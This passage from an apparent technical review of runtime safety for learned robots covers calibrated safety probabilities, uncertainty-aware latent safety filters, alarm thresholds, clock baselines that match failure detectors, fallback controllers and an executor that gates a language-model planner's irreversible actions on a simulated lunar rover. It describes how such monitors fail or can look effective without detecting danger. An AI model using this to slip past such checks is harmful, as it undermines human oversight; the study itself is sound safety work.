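Mao and colleagues conclude that a probability of safety is more useful than a safe-or-unsafe prediction, and they calibrate that probability in two stages. The first stage adjusts the network's scores on held-out data, so that cases with a predicted 90% chance of safety turn out safe about 90% of the time. At the longest horizon, this adjustment reduced the direct network's average calibration error from 14 percentage points to 0.9 for the racing car, and from 28 to 7.5 for the physical cars.

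The second stage bounds the remaining error. It sorts the predictions into bins of equal size and draws many random samples from each bin. For each sample, it compares the average predicted chance of safety with the share of cases that were safe. The conformal quantile of these differences is the bin's error bound. With a 95% target, the bounds held in 96% to 98.5% of tests. They averaged 9 percentage points for the racing car, 4 for the cart and 6 for the physical cars.

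Bounds this wide can't support a 1% limit, since with an error of up to 6 points, a predicted failure chance of 1% could be as high as 7%. The guarantee also covers only the average within a bin, so some cases, like the deliveries across the loading bay, can be much riskier than their bin suggests. The formal definition of safety applies only to the chosen future step, so a car counts as safe even if it leaves its lane and returns before that step.

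Another weakness of the forecasting design is that the world model's predicted images become distorted. Mao and colleagues tested the part that judges safety on 500 strongly distorted, hand-labelled forecasts. The table shows the share of unsafe images that this part judged safe.

| System | Ordinary images | Distorted forecasts | Distorted forecasts, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 0.4% | 52.8% | 7.1% |
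| Cart and pole | 0.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Physical cars | 2.7% | 18.3% | 9.2% |

The adaptation makes several altered copies of each image, for example by rotating it, and adjusts the network to give one confident answer for all of them. This needs no new labels, but it rewards consistency, so it can make the network more confident in a wrong answer.

It is also designed for distorted images, not new kinds of motion. When the motion is new, Mao and colleagues expect the network to become less certain and the error bounds to widen. But the method fixes each bin's bound in advance, so a confident wrong prediction gets the same bound as a confident correct one.

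### Latent safety filters

A latent safety filter checks each action before the robot takes it. "Latent" refers to the short list of numbers into which a world model compresses its observations. The filter learns from simulated rollouts how close the robot would come to failure from each state if it did everything possible to stay safe. If the proposed action would lead to a state with too little margin, the filter substitutes a fallback action.

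Errors in the model cause errors in the filter. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* gives an example in which a simulated car drives into a dangerous region that is missing from the training data. The model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place, so the filter doesn't detect the danger.

The paper's filter, UNISafe, treats any prediction that is too uncertain as a failure. It measures uncertainty by how much an ensemble's predictions differ beyond the random noise that each network predicts. Conformal prediction sets the uncertainty threshold from held-out runs so that the filter rarely flags familiar transitions.

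The filter's accuracy depends heavily on its threshold. In a driving test with no failures in the training data, the calibrated filter recognized 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognized to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 increased that share only to 96% and reduced the share of safe states recognized to 85%. A filter that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar recognized 56% of unsafe states.

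In a second simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The test used 1,000 starting positions for each filter.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, random noise included in the uncertainty | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

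UNISafe halved the failure rate, but one run in five still failed. The conformal guarantee limits how often the filter flags normal transitions, but it doesn't establish what share of dangerous ones the filter catches. The paper acknowledges that the system as a whole has no guarantee.

A filter also can't distinguish situations that the model compresses into the same numbers. This is why the camera-only robot that Kim and colleagues tested so often refused to pour from an empty bottle. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures how much safe and unsafe cases overlap in this way, so a builder can compare models by how many safe actions a filter must refuse with each.

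### Setting the alarm threshold

Suppose 1% of deliveries are heading for a collision. An alarm catches 90% of these and also goes off in 5% of the others. In 10,000 deliveries, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Heading for a collision | 90 | 10 |
| Not heading for a collision | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, are right. A higher threshold might catch 60% of the dangerous runs and go off in 1% of the others. Then 38% of alarms would be right, but the alarm would miss 40 collisions instead of 10.

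An alarm can be worth having even if most of its alerts are false. If every alarm led to a safe stop, the first threshold would reduce collisions from 100 to 10. But suppose the robot stops in time in only 80% of the dangerous runs the alarm detects, and each needless stop has a 2% chance of causing another vehicle to hit the robot. There would then be about 38 collisions: 10 that the alarm missed, 18 where the robot stopped too late and about 10 caused by needless stops. If more than about 15% of needless stops caused a collision, the alarm would cause more collisions than it prevented.

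Builders usually have many normal runs and few failures, so they often calibrate the false alarm rate. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) smooths the anomaly score of each normal run, takes its highest value, and sets the threshold at a high quantile of these values. This limits the share of normal runs that raise a false alarm, which is much stricter than applying the same limit to each step. The paper warns that its limit may not hold in use, because measurements close together in time are correlated, parts wear out and sensors drift.

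Adding detectors also adds false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which combines one detector for erratic actions with another for lack of progress. If each gives false alarms in 5% of normal runs and either can stop the robot, the robot will stop in up to 10% of them. Sentinel detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them.

#### When a clock does as well as the alarm

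An alarm can score well in tests without detecting any danger. In many tests, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds but continues to the time limit if it fails. An alarm set to go off after a fixed time will therefore sound in most failed runs and few successful ones.

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared such a clock with FIPER, a published failure detector, on five robot tasks. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four tasks, and on an object-pushing task it scored 97% against FIPER's 71%. In 816 new episodes of another robot policy, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's score from 50% to 97%.

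A fairer test compares only the runs still going at a given moment, when a clock can do no better than 50%. A quarter of the way through the time limit, FIPER scored 53% on the pushing task and between 55% and 67% on the three other tasks with enough data. The clock never significantly beat FIPER on a measure that gives more credit for early alarms, but Li and colleagues still conclude that nobody has established useful early warning for the monitors they tested. A delivery that takes unusually long may well be in trouble, but by then it may be too late to avoid a collision.

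### What makes a fallback safe

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) distinguishes safe states from recoverable ones. A state is safe if no failure has happened yet, and recoverable if the fallback controller can also bring the system back without a failure. The alarm has to go off while the system is still recoverable, and the paper describes confusing the two kinds of state as a common error.

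Suppose the robot is driving toward a shelf at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². It needs 2 metres to stop. If detecting the problem and switching controllers takes half a second, it needs another metre, so the alarm has to come at least 3 metres before the shelf. On a slippery floor that halves the braking force, the alarm has to come at least 5 metres before the shelf. A builder who calculates the stopping distance with the planner's model therefore repeats the planner's error in the fallback.

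Some failures happen too quickly for an alarm that relies on observed deviations. In the cells beside a shelf, one slip causes a collision, so the first deviation the alarm could detect is the collision. The robot has to slow down or choose another route before it reaches those cells.

The fallback also needs enough control over the robot. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* requires that the fallback can act more strongly than the controller it replaces, since otherwise it can't undo what that controller did. A learned fallback may also choose the wrong action. In the wax experiment by Kim and colleagues, the camera-only safety controller usually intervened before the wax overheated, but it rarely chose an action that lifted the pan.

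*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a system with several fallback controllers. Each controller has a certified region from which it can recover, and the system switches to a controller only inside that controller's region. During operation, the system uses only the part of each region that is valid under every condition currently possible. The warehouse robot, for example, would assume the longer stopping distance unless a sensor had ruled out a slippery floor.

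Handing control back needs its own test, or control may keep switching between the two controllers. In the paper's system, the fallbacks have a fixed order, which limits the number of switches between them during a recovery.

#### How frequent stops change the task

With the first alarm threshold, a robot that makes 100 deliveries a day stops about six times, and about five of those stops are needless. If a worker takes 10 minutes to clear each stop, the robot loses an hour a day. Workers may also begin restarting it without looking.

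A stopped robot can block an aisle and send other robots along routes that their calibration runs rarely covered. The failure rate also depends on the planner, the alarm and the fallback together, so a builder who changes the alarm threshold has to start counting failures again from zero.

### Checks that do not trust the planner

The executor, the program that carries out a plan, can also check actions without using the planner's predictions. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such an executor for a simulated rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at a Moon base. A language model plans the work, and the executor allows a reversible action unless it has evidence that one of the action's conditions is not met, because a wrong guess only wastes time. It allows an irreversible action only after measurements or trusted data have confirmed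 every condition.

Two actions count as irreversible: removing a module from a powered unit, which ruins the connector and requires approval from Earth, and handing over cargo, which then locks in place. If a condition is unconfirmed, the executor looks for the quickest measurements that can settle it in time. If there are none, for example because Earth will set before an approval can arrive, the executor stops and reports which action it can't safely perform.

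Huang, Wei and colleagues prove that no irreversible action will run while one of its listed conditions is false. This holds for any planner, however bad its proposals, and even if every entry in the inventory record is wrong. The proof relies on the declared model of the base, which lists each action's conditions and effects. It assumes that actions change only what the model lists, that the trusted starting facts are true, and that conclusive measurements are correct. Completing the mission still depends on the planner.

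In 21,000 simplified trials with error-free measurements, the executor never ran a hazardous action, meaning an irreversible action with a false condition. Under a looser rule, which allowed any action without evidence against it, the executor ran a hazardous action in about 7% of trials. In 58 runs with a full physics simulation, the executor held back all 23 irreversible actions with unconfirmed conditions, four of which the researchers had inserted. Under the looser rule, it ran all 21 such actions, and 8 were hazardous.

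On their own, 58 clean runs only show that fewer than about 5% of runs are hazardous, so most of the assurance comes from the proof and its assumptions. Measurements in the physics simulation were wrong 0.7% of the time. In the simplified trials, no hazardous actions occurred at measurement error rates of up to 2%, and 2 occurred in 1,000 trials at 5%. Those errors were independent, though, and a camera with a persistent fault could repeatedly register the same false condition as true.

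#### When the declared model left out a cause

In six of the sixteen missions, the fault had a cause that the declared model didn't include. In one, a closed shutter made a power unit overheat, so it switched off again after every reset. Conventional pre-written procedures completed none of these missions in their original form. With the language model as planner, the rover completed all 18 of its standard runs on them. The planner inferred likely causes from the equipment data and camera images, and the executor let it try reversible remedies.

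The safety guarantee held because none of the missing causes made an irreversible action dangerous. If removing a module could also start a fire for a reason not on the list, the executor would still allow the removal whenever every listed condition was true. A warehouse model that leaves out people has the same weakness.

The rover also dropped something in 10 of 196 attempts to pick up or place an item, and 5 of the 58 runs ended unsuccessfully with an item on the ground, where the rover couldn't pick it up. Most picking and placing counted as reversible, because the definition considers only what happens when actions work as intended. The count of hazardous actions therefore leaves out these losses, although an operator would probably call them failures.

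The checks also took time. On the nine hardest missions, the median run took 991 seconds, compared with 801 under the looser rule. On one delivery, a 6-second reading added about 8 minutes because the rover first had to put down the item it was carrying. These figures exclude the language model's running time, a median of 744 seconds per run, because the simulation stopped the mission clock while the model ran.

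This approach suits a robot with a few clearly irreversible actions. For the warehouse robot, any move near a person could cause an injury, so the executor would have to confirm that the path was clear before almost every step. That check would be only as reliable as the robot's sensors are at detecting people.
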